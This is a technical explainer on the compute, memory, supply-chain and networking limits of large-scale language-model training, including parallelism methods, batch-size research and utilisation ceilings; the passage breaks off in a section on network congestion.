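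Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model ran at 148 trillion useful FLOP/s on each A100, and its 405-billion-parameter model ran at about 400 trillion on each H100. This 2.7-fold gain is well above the 1.6-fold gain in memory bandwidth between the two chips and closer to the 3.2-fold gain in arithmetic speed. A gain that large would have been very unlikely if memory bandwidth had been the only limit in both runs. The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the later model was much larger and ran on eight times as many chips.

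Some parts of training have low arithmetic intensity. The weight update performs only a few operations on each number it reads, but it happens once per step. On Meta's 16,384 H100s, a step of 16 million tokens took about six seconds. Even if every chip had read and rewritten its entire 80 gigabytes of memory, the update would have taken about 50 milliseconds, or less than 1% of the step. Operations on single values between the matrix multiplications are more frequent, but software can often combine them with a multiplication to avoid reading and writing the data separately.

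The margin shrinks when developers divide a model among more chips, because each chip then works on smaller matrices. Larger batches can compensate up to a point. Sparse models have a similar problem even when they aren't divided among more chips. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 56. To give every expert at least 299 tokens, the chips would have to process almost 17,000 tokens together.

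During reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks by writing out its attempts token by token, so this stage of training needs memory bandwidth much as serving users does. Memory bandwidth is a poor general explanation for slow pretraining, but it can matter a great deal for models with a large reinforcement-learning stage, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI made by training Kimi K3 further in this way.

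### What has to fit in memory

Training needs much more memory than running a finished model. In a common setup, the weight update uses a method called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. One tracks the gradient and the other its square. With 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the chips store:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
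| More precise copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The last three entries make up the optimiser state. The 32-bit copy is necessary because one step usually changes a weight only slightly. A 16-bit number has about three significant digits, so rounding could erase the change.

A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, therefore needs 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model needs 6.5 terabytes, which would fill 81 H100s, or 0.5% of the 16,384 that trained it. A large cluster has ample memory in total, but no single chip or node can hold such a model. The cluster also keeps many copies of the model to process different parts of each batch.

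These figures leave out the activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs later. Activations take up more memory as the number of tokens being processed grows. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, and a vector of its full width takes up 32 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Storing one such vector per layer for every token in an 8,192-token sequence would take 34 gigabytes. Each layer produces the equivalent of more than ten of these vectors per token, so the activations for a single sequence could fill the memory of several H100s.

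Models still need many chips, but the gap between model size and the memory of a single chip has widened far less than the trend from 2018 to 2022 implied. Gholami and colleagues found that the largest language models grew 410-fold every two years in that period, while the memory of a single chip only doubled, and they expected memory capacity to become a severe obstacle. But growth in model size was already slowing. The largest dense model in the earlier table of disclosed sizes has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and even the sparse Kimi K3 has only 16 times as many. The memory of one chip grew about sevenfold between the first A100 and Rubin, from 40 to 288 gigabytes.

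### Sharding, recomputation and shorter numbers

If every copy of the model stores all 16 bytes per parameter, most of that memory holds duplicates. Sharding removes them by assigning each copy one slice of the parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe how this works for the optimiser state. The chips first sum their gradients so that each receives the total for its own slice. Each chip then updates that slice and sends the new weights to the others.

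An ordinary all-reduce can use the same two exchanges, one to add up the slices and one to distribute the results, so sharding the optimiser state does not have to increase the amount of data sent over the network.

If N copies share the gradients and optimiser state but each keeps a full set of 16-bit weights, the memory per parameter falls to:

2 + 14/N bytes

With 64 copies, this is 2.2 bytes instead of 16. The saving approaches a factor of eight, the figure Gholami and colleagues give for Microsoft's ZeRO software. A model of GPT-3's size would still need 350 gigabytes for the weights in each copy, more than four A100s can hold. Developers can shard the weights too, but the chips then have to fetch each layer's weights from one another during the forward and backward passes, which adds traffic.

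Recomputation reduces the memory needed for activations by discarding some results of the forward pass and recalculating them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, an increase of a third. According to Gholami and colleagues, choosing carefully which results to save can cut the memory for activations by up to a factor of five with 20% more computation. That is slightly less than the 25% in the run on 6,144 TPU v4 chips described earlier. At the same rate, 20% more computation would have lengthened Meta's 67-day run to 80 days.

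Shorter numbers save time and memory, but the memory saving is smaller than their length suggests. Storing weights and gradients in 8 bits instead of 16 reduces the total from 16 bytes per parameter to 14, because the 32-bit optimiser state stays the same. The saving is larger for activations, which can shrink by half. The main drawback is the risk to accuracy. Gholami and colleagues write that developers had found it difficult to train with numbers much shorter than 16 bits, although mixtures of 8-bit and 16-bit formats looked promising. Nvidia now advertises a 4-bit training speed for Rubin, but that speed is useful only if models still learn well in the 4-bit format.

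Developers can also move some data to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper, but the connection to it is slow. Epoch AI puts the standard link between server and accelerator at 128 gigabytes per second in 2023, a twenty-sixth of the H100's own memory bandwidth. Using server memory can work for data that a chip needs only once per step, such as the optimiser state, but not for weights that it reads constantly.

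Memory capacity can also rule out some training methods. Gholami and colleagues discuss second-order optimisers, which use more information about how the error changes and may need less trial and error to set up. But existing ones take three to four times as much memory.

### The supply of memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and mounts each one beside its memory stacks on a layer of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC calls this packaging process CoWoS. Nvidia cannot finish an accelerator without the processor, the memory stacks and a place on the packaging line.

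In 2023 packaging held back production of the H100. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that September that the shortage was in CoWoS packaging capacity, not in processors. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to ease in about a year and a half. The 80% covers all of TSMC's customers for this kind of packaging, so it cannot be used to work out how many H100s Nvidia could otherwise have sold. Memory was also tight, because SK hynix was almost the only supplier of the type of HBM in the H100. Each H100 uses five stacks of HBM, so the estimated 500,000 chips that Nvidia shipped that year needed about 2.5 million stacks.

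By late 2026 the memory itself was in short supply. Nam (2026) reported in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter and expected the global memory shortage to last through 2030. Long-term contracts with 14 cloud companies covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

SK hynix also said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. This includes orders still under negotiation as well as signed contracts. The company said customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, but actual demand could be lower because buyers in a shortage may ask several suppliers for the same memory. The deposits in SK hynix's long-term contracts reduce the risk of such duplicate orders, but only for the volumes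 under contract.

The other two large producers were in a similar position. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Ate the Memory Market* that Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and that Micron had presold at least $150 billion of memory under multiyear contracts.

Building factories will not solve the problem quickly. SK hynix planned to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to spend much more on new capacity in 2027. But 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reported that the company's managers warned that more factories did not necessarily mean more supply. HBM takes more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory, and each new generation of the production process increases output by less.

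In July, *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cited industry sources who expected HBM prices to more than double in 2027. They attributed the rise to demand for Rubin, the higher production cost of HBM4, the newest type, and the share of supply already under long-term contract. Later, *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) relayed a Korea Economic Daily report that a 36-gigabyte stack of HBM4 could rise from $600 to $1,300. A Rubin chip with 288 gigabytes needs eight such stacks, so its memory would cost $10,400 instead of $4,800. For an installation of 40,000 chips, the difference would be $224 million. Both sets of prices are forecasts, and large customers may have negotiated other terms.

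Some customers have responded by using shorter stacks. With the same number of DRAM chips, a manufacturer can make three stacks of eight layers instead of two of twelve. SK hynix's managers said that customers were doing this to build more accelerators from limited supplies. Removing layers reduces a stack's capacity but need not reduce its bandwidth, which depends on the connection to the processor. Shorter stacks may suit large training clusters, which have far more total memory than their models need. They are less suitable for serving users with long conversations, because the key-value caches take up so much memory.

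The shortage may also affect Nvidia's next chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* reported that the designs under test included one with only 192 gigabytes, the same capacity as a B200. Eight HBM4 stacks would hold that much with eight layers each instead of twelve.

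## Splitting one model across many chips, and how far this can go

Developers can divide a training run among chips by the tokens in a batch, by the width of each layer, by the sequence of layers and, in sparse models, by experts. Each method requires the chips to exchange data, which takes up more of their time as the number of chips grows. In November 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that utilisation in three-month runs on ordinary H100 servers would start to fall above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, and that latency would make such runs impossible above about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

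### Data parallelism and the cost of an all-reduce

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of the batch and then combine their gradients in an all-reduce. Chips wait if they run out of other work before the all-reduce finishes.

Suppose n chips each hold one number and all need the total. No chip can have the total until n − 1 messages have arrived, because the sum must include every other chip's number. Each of the other n − 1 chips then needs at least one more message. That makes at least 2(n − 1) messages in all, or 2(n − 1)/n per chip, which is close to 2 when n is large.

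A model with 175 billion parameters has 350 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, so each copy has to receive about 700 gigabytes per training step. If a copy occupies 64 chips, each chip receives about 11 gigabytes. This takes 0.44 seconds over a link of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second.

Janapa Reddi gives a formula that also includes latency:

all-reduce time = 2 × (n − 1)/n × (bytes ÷ bandwidth) + 2(n − 1) × latency

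With 250 copies and a latency of 5 microseconds, the second term adds only 2.5 milliseconds. This term grows with n because the formula is for chips that pass partial sums around a ring. Other arrangements need fewer successive steps.

The exchange matters more as developers add chips to a fixed job. The following figures assume a batch of 4 million tokens and A100s that calculate at 40% of their peak speed:

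| A100s | Copies of the model | Tokens per copy | Calculation per step, seconds | All-reduce, seconds | All-reduce as a share of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 250,000 | 33 | 0.41 | 1% |
| 16,000 | 250 | 16,000 | 2.1 | 0.44 | 21% |
| 64,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 83% |

Each copy has fewer tokens to process, but it still has to receive about two numbers for every parameter. Software can overlap part of this exchange with calculation by sending the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass continues through the earlier ones. At 64,000 chips, however, there is little calculation left to overlap with the exchange.

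### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across a group of chips. The chips all work on the same tokens, but each calculates only part of the result, so they have to combine their parts with an all-reduce after every one or two matrix multiplications. The next multiplication cannot start until the all-reduce finishes.

If n chips split each layer along one dimension, together they receive 4 × layers × width × (n − 1) numbers per token. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so a group of eight chips would together receive 116 megabytes per token. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each chip would receive 118 gigabytes.

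The NVLink connections inside an H100 server carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction and would take 0.26 seconds for this transfer. A network link of 50 gigabytes per second would take 2.4 seconds. At the speed Meta measured, eight H100s would take about 6.2 seconds to do the calculation itself. The formula describes a simplified layer. A standard layer handles attention in a separate step and needs about twice the traffic. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips that have very fast links, because transfers over slower links take so much longer.

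For large groups of chips, it is better to cut the matrices along both dimensions, because total traffic then grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The group processes some tokens and passes the results to the next stage. The backward pass goes through the stages in reverse.

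This method needs little communication, because only one vector per token crosses each boundary in each direction. With 16 stages, the same model would send about one megabyte per token, less than 1% of the tensor-parallel traffic. The drawback is idle time. If the whole batch moved through 16 stages as one block, only one stage would be working at any moment, and each chip would be idle 94% of the time.

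Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the last stage waits p − 1 turns for its first microbatch and then works for m turns. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse, so:

idle fraction = (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

In a pipeline with 16 stages, the chips are idle 48% of the time when the batch is split into 16 microbatches and 19% when it is split into 64. Using more microbatches reduces the idle time but leaves fewer tokens in each, so each chip performs fewer operations for every weight it reads from memory.

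Two refinements reduce the idle time. The first, interleaving, gives each stage several separate blocks of layers, so each microbatch passes through the pipeline several times. With four passes, 16 stages and 64 microbatches, the idle fraction falls to 5.5%, but pipeline traffic roughly quadruples. The second changes the order of the backward pass. An earlier stage needs only the gradients of the next layer's inputs, so chips can calculate the gradients of the weights later, when they would otherwise be idle. This can eliminate the idle time with at least 2p − 1 microbatches, but it uses about twice as much memory as interleaving.

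### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places the experts of a sparse model on different chips. The router sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results go to the next layer. If the router chooses some experts more often than others, their chips have more work and the other chips have to wait for them to finish. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the router spreads tokens evenly.

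They also assume one expert per token. With that assumption, a model as wide and deep as Meta's, with 64 groups of experts, would generate about eight megabytes of traffic per token. Kimi K3 uses 16 experts per token, which can multiply the traffic by up to 16 for a given width and depth.

### Combining the four methods

The table shows how many numbers all the chips together receive in one training step. Each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. N is the number of parameters, B the tokens per batch, L the number of layers, w the model's width, f the larger width inside each layer, and n the number of parts.

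| Method | What developers divide | What the chips send | Total traffic per step | Main reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Tokens in the batch | Gradients | 2N(n − 1) | All-reduce at the end of the step |
| Tensor | Weight matrices | Partial results within layers | About 8BL√(wfn) for large n | All-reduces in every layer |
| Pipeline | Sequence of layers | Results between stages | 2Bw(n − 1) without interleaving | Filling and emptying the pipeline |
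| Expert | Experts in each layer | Tokens' vectors | 2Bw(L − 1)(n − 1)/n | Uneven routing |

Large training runs combine several ways of splitting the work because the number of chips is the product of the splits, while the traffic between chips is roughly their sum. The Falcon-180B run used 64 copies of the model, each split into eight pipeline stages of eight chips, for a total of 4,096 chips.

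If the only aim were to minimize network traffic, the best way to use 16 times as many chips for a large dense run would be to double the number of copies, double the number of stages and quadruple the number of tensor slices. Total traffic would then double. Each chip would do a sixteenth of its previous arithmetic but handle an eighth of its previous traffic, so it would move twice as much data for each operation. Some increase in data per operation is unavoidable unless the job also grows.

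### Why batches cannot grow without limit

Doubling the batch size lets twice as many chips each do the same amount of work. But increasing the batch size eventually stops helping the model learn. A gradient calculated from a few tokens is a noisy estimate of the best direction for the update. More tokens reduce the noise, until the estimate is accurate enough that reducing it further makes little difference.

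McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much gradients vary between examples. If the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, doubling it gives 83% more progress per step, so a run needs little more than half as many steps. Once the batch equals the noise scale, doubling it gives only 33% more progress per step for twice the computation. The critical batch size is around this point. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) defines it as the size beyond which the number of steps needed to reach a given loss falls much more slowly than the batch grows. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes it from the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest final loss.

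Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this theory to predict that the critical batch grows with the sixth root of training compute. Starting from about 4 million tokens for a model like GPT-3, their rule gives 27 million for a dense model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The batch would be only about six times larger for about 67,000 times as much training compute.

### The utilisation limit

Their calculation starts from the smallest piece of work that keeps a chip busy: a block of s × s weights applied to k tokens. For a dense model, the steps are:

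1. Give each of the L layers its own pipeline stage. To avoid idle time, cut each copy's share of the batch into 2L microbatches.
2. With k tokens in each microbatch, the batch is large enough for B/(2Lk) copies of the model.
3. Each layer has two weight matrices, so one matrix has N/(2L) parameters, enough for N/(2Ls²) chips.
4. Multiply the number of stages, copies and slices. The largest number of chips that can stay busy is BN/(4Ls²k).
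5. If each chip performs C multiply-adds per second for t seconds, the cluster performs BNCt/(4Ls²k) in total. Under the Chinchilla rule, training needs 60N² multiply-adds, or 120N² FLOP. Setting the two equal gives:

N = BCt/(240Ls²k)

Network speed determines the size of the weight block. For each piece of work, a chip performs 6s²k multiply-adds and receives about 8sk numbers from other chips. The arithmetic and the communication take equal time when s = 4C/(3W), where W is how many numbers the network link delivers per second. Memory speed determines k, because a chip has to read and rewrite the running total of each weight's gradient for every microbatch. This gives k = C/M, where M is how many numbers the chip's memory can move per second in each direction.

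Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server with eight H100s as one large chip, because the links between servers are the tightest bottleneck. Such a server can do at most 3.96 × 10^15 multiply-adds per second, so s is about 26,400 and k is 591. With 4 million tokens per batch, 100 layers and three months (7.8 million seconds) of training, N is about 12.5 trillion parameters. Training that model takes about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would require 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million H100s, all running at full speed.

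The fixed values of 4 million tokens and 100 layers look too low for such a large model. But the result depends only on their ratio, which stays roughly constant if both grow as expected.

They also built a simulation that adds several levels of on-chip memory, latency and the lower clock speeds of hot chips. For each cluster, it searches for the fastest combination of the four methods. They placed the limit where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain, and again got 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models on H100s. The simulation shares the simple formula's assumptions about batches and depth, so the agreement between the two results does not test those assumptions.

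It also omits hardware failures. Most of the omissions make the results too optimistic, and real runs would probably lose efficiency earlier.

### Faster arithmetic can lower the ceiling

The paper's figures for three generations of eight-chip servers, in 16-bit arithmetic, are:

| Server | Multiply-adds per second | Network, numbers per second | Memory, numbers per second | s | k | Utilisation limit, FLOP |
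|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 5.0 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 26,700 | 278 | 1 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 1.25 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^11 | 3.1 × 10^12 | 16,700 | 401 | 3 × 10^28 |
| H100 | 3.96 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^11 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 26,400 | 591 | 2 × 10^28 |

Putting the expressions for s and k into the formula for N shows how the limit depends on the hardware:

utilisation limit ∝ W⁴ × M² ÷ C⁴

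If arithmetic becomes twice as fast and nothing else changes, the limit falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed rose 3.2-fold but network and memory bandwidth rose less, so the limit fell by about a quarter. If both bandwidths had also risen 3.2-fold, the limit would have risen tenfold.

The A100 row is for the 40-gigabyte version. For the 80-gigabyte version in Meta's clusters, the limit is about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, more than twice the H100's. From the V100 to the A100, by contrast, network bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic speed, and the limit rose about 20-fold.

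Efficient scaling ends at a slightly smaller training run with H100s than with A100s, but developers would need less than a quarter as many chips to reach that limit. The lower limit therefore doesn't make the H100 a worse chip. Reaching the A100's limit in three months would take more than ten million A100s running at full speed.

### The latency limit

If bandwidth is the bottleneck, adding chips still shortens the run, though each chip does less useful work per second. With a good combination of methods, utilisation might fall with the fourth root of the number of chips, so 16 times as many chips would do eight times as much work in the same time. Latency sets an absolute limit on how short the run can be, because some operations must happen in sequence.

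The simplified model has two matrix multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two successive ones in the backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each. They measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny multiplication on an A100 with standard software, and they doubled it to cover the network. The calculation is then:

1. One training step takes at least 4 × 100 layers × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
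2. Three months, or 7.8 million seconds, allow at most 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on at most 8.7 × 10^15 tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for about 430 trillion parameters.
5. Training compute is 120 × (4.3 × 10^14)², or about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* does the same calculation with 120 layers and gets about 400 trillion parameters.

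A run this close to the limit would use its chips very inefficiently. To keep them busy, each microbatch must contain enough work to last the 9 microseconds, which lowers the limit ninefold, to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

Latency was negligible for the runs of 2023. In the Falcon-180B run, one matrix multiplication on one chip took about a millisecond, more than 100 times the latency of 9 microseconds. Cost would also stop developers long before latency did. At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per hour for an H100, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

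Both limits depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. If batches can be twice as large, the limits rise fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimates reliable only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

### What newer research on batch size changes

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a rule in which batch size grows with about the cube root of training compute instead of the sixth root. In the simulation, this raises the utilisation limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of the models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

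Zhang and colleagues proposed a less extreme rule the same year, in which the critical batch grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Epoch AI found that this rule moves the limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens. It gives Zhang and colleagues' formula as 22.91 × tokens^0.47, while Epoch AI gives it as 17.75 × tokens^0.47. For the 260 trillion tokens of a run at the original limit, the two versions give about 140 million and 105 million tokens per batch, compared with 27 million under the sixth-root rule.

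In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly. They took saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training. They trained each version for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes, then looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss.

In both models, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, which weakens the theory behind the sixth-root rule. If 17 million tokens were also the maximum for a model with trillions of parameters, the utilisation limit would fall to about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. It is unclear whether the same maximum would apply, because both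 models in the experiment were small and other studies found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training text.

The measurements also suggested starting with small batches and doubling their size as the critical size grows. With this schedule, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43% fewer steps.

The method used to update the weights also matters. Most developers have used Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each parameter's update separately. Two newer methods, Muon and SOAP, account for how the gradients within a weight matrix relate to one another. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and SOAP with AdamW at Nvidia, using a baseline of 25 million tokens per batch. Muon and SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW got worse.

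Larger batches still had a cost. Nvidia trained a sparse model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens:

| Method and batch size | Score on MMLU | Score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 25 million tokens | 73.4% | 54.5% |
| Muon, 25 million tokens | 73.7% | 58.2% |
| Muon, 50 million tokens | 74.8% | 56.8% |
| Muon, 75 million tokens | 74.0% | 55.6% |

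Muon with the largest batch did better than AdamW with the smallest on both tests, but Muon's MMLU-Pro score fell as the batch grew. Khona and colleagues also found that larger batches typically led to higher loss than smaller ones in longer runs. Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, but the usual way of dividing the optimiser state between chips can split them, so Nvidia's software gives each chip complete matrices.

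If a run at the original limit could use 100 million tokens per batch instead of 27 million, at the same depth, the utilisation limit would rise about 14-fold, to nearly 3 × 10^29 FLOP. But Nvidia's largest experiments used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a run at the original limit would use 400,000 times as much.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model also suggests that the sixth-root rule is too cautious. It trained on 16 million tokens per step, while the rule gives about 9 million for its training compute. On balance, the rule is more likely to make the utilisation limit too low than too high, but nobody has published a test large enough to show by how much.

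### Depth and sparsity

The evidence on depth is thinner. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a rule to the models in the Chinchilla study:

layers ≈ 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27

The pattern predicts 120 layers for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which has 126. This shows that developers still follow the pattern, though they may not have to. If a model with half as many layers and wider matrices learned equally well, both limits would rise fourfold. The Chinchilla study did not test whether its depths were optimal, so the effect of a shallower design on performance is unknown.

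Sparsity can raise or lower the limits. For a model that uses one of E experts per token, both formulas gain a factor of 1/E, because each expert receives fewer tokens. If sparsity also allows larger batches, it raises the limits only when batch size grows faster than the square root of E. The simulation assumes that batch size grows exactly as the square root of E. It puts the utilisation limit on H100s at 7 × 10^28 FLOP for sparse models and 2 × 10^28 for dense ones.

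Khona and colleagues explain why sparse models might tolerate larger batches. If eight of 256 experts are active per token, the average expert processes only about 3 million tokens from a batch of 100 million. But the shared parts of the model process every token, so they may reach their critical batch size first. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) finds that the optimal batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens, with a further adjustment for sparsity. The sparsest models in the experiments activate one part in 64. The critical batch size may not follow the same pattern as the optimal one.

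Sparsity also changes the best model size. In the experiments in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), sparser models reached a lower loss for the same number of operations, with more total parameters and fewer active ones. The extra parameters add gradients for the chips to exchange, and having fewer active parameters leaves less computation to overlap with that exchange. The design with the lowest loss for a given number of operations may therefore not be the fastest to train on a real cluster.

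### Larger groups of fast links

The simulation also tested better hardware. The table gives the training compute at which utilisation starts to fall:

| Hardware | Dense models, FLOP | Sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary H100 servers | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
| All latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |

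Faster links alone raise the limit for dense models 20-fold, after which latency becomes the bottleneck. A tenfold cut in latency would raise the limit set by latency 100-fold. But Epoch AI notes that since 2017 latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

The groups of chips joined at NVLink speed have grown from eight chips to 72, though no network joins all chips at that speed. If a group has nine times as many chips, and each chip keeps its own link to the outside, C, W and M all rise ninefold for the group. The formula then implies, roughly, that the smallest efficient piece stays the same size and the utilisation limit rises 81-fold.

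The newer chips' faster arithmetic offsets part of that gain. A B200 has 2.3 times the 16-bit speed of an H100 and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. If its network link stayed at 400 gigabits per second, the limit for groups of 72 would be about 17 times the H100's, or 3 × 10^29 FLOP. With links twice as fast, latency would replace bandwidth as the main constraint and set the limit at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. This extrapolation assumes that the links inside each group are fast enough, and it has the same uncertainties about batches and depth as the original.

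### How close the largest runs are

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on groups of this kind. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the run as the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Nvidia's chief executive put the system at over 100,000 Grace Blackwell NVLink72 units. The article's text calls these units server racks, which would mean more than seven million chips, but given Brockman's description, the headline must be right to call them GPUs.

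On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data listed GPT-6 Astra as the model with the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is plausible, since 100,000 B200s running at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic would take about four months to do that much computation. The utilisation limit for ordinary H100 servers is about 21 times higher. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their paper, the limit was 400 times higher than the largest known run, which used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

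Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP during 2028. If the rough figure of 3 × 10^29 FLOP for groups of 72 chips is right, the largest run now uses less than 1/300 of the limit for its hardware, and runs would reach that limit in about 2030.

Both ends of the gap are uncertain. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that even Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may already have taken place. The database's totals also include training done after pretraining. Separate groups of chips can generate the text for reinforcement learning without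 exchanging gradients at every step, so not all of the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP counts towards a limit on one tightly connected run.

Colossus 2, the largest known site, could not reach the original limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months either. If all 1.475 million of its H100-equivalents trained one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, less than a quarter of the limit. At the 2024 rental price and the same utilisation, a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP on H100s would cost about $49 billion.

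## The networks that join the chips, and the utilisation they reach

Published training runs on more than 10,000 chips in 2023 and 2024 reached between 38% and 55% utilisation. All of these runs were far below the theoretical limits on splitting a model across chips, so the losses came from problems such as congested networks, idle time in pipelines and slow machines. Hardware failures also took up some of the elapsed time.

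### Fast links inside a node, slower links outside

An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink to the other chips in its node, but only 50 to chips in other nodes.

Developers built the slower level from InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and Nvidia is its main supplier. Ethernet is the ordinary standard for data centres, and many companies make equipment for it. Both allow a network card to write into another server's memory without involving that server's processor. Engineers call the Ethernet version RoCE.

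Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) describes an InfiniBand network that gives each node 1,600 gigabits per second, or 200 for each of its eight A100s. The switches form a two-level Clos network, in which chips connect to the lower switches and every lower switch connects to every upper switch. Data sent between chips on different lower switches passes through only one upper switch, which can be any of them.

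The size of such a network depends on its switches:

number of chips = chips per lower switch × ports per upper switch

For example, 20 chips on each lower switch and 800 ports on each upper switch give 16,000 chips, the maximum for Meta's design. If each lower switch also has 20 uplinks of the same speed, all its chips can send data upwards at full speed at once. With five uplinks, they would share a quarter of that capacity, an oversubscription of four to one. Meta's network had no oversubscription.

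The Ethernet cluster that trained the largest Llama 3 model needed a third level of switches. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, GPUs within a pod of 3,072 could all communicate at full speed, but the top level, which joined the eight pods, was oversubscribed seven to one. If every GPU had sent data to another pod at once, each would have had about 7 gigabytes per second instead of 50.

Meta could avoid most of that loss by choosing carefully where to place each copy of the model. A copy used 128 GPUs, so a pod had room for 24. When copies add up their gradients by passing partial sums around a ring, each one sends data only to the next. If the copies in a pod are next to each other in the ring, only one in 24 sends data to another pod, and the top level of the network had capacity for one in seven to do so.

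In a paper on Meta's Ethernet networks, Gangidi and colleagues (2024) list the all-reduce as an exchange that tolerates oversubscription. An all-to-all, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip, needs full capacity between all parts of the network. Sparse models create this pattern when they send tokens to experts on different chips. A network that worked well for Llama 3 could therefore work poorly for a sparse model, unless the experts of each copy of the model stay within one pod.

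### How a few large streams cause congestion

A Clos network can have enough total capacity and still become congested. Switches normally choose each data stream's route by a calculation on the sender's and receiver's addresses, which works much like a random draw. The load evens out when there are thousands of small streams, but training produces a few very large ones. Each of these can fill a link, so two sent over the same link can congest it.

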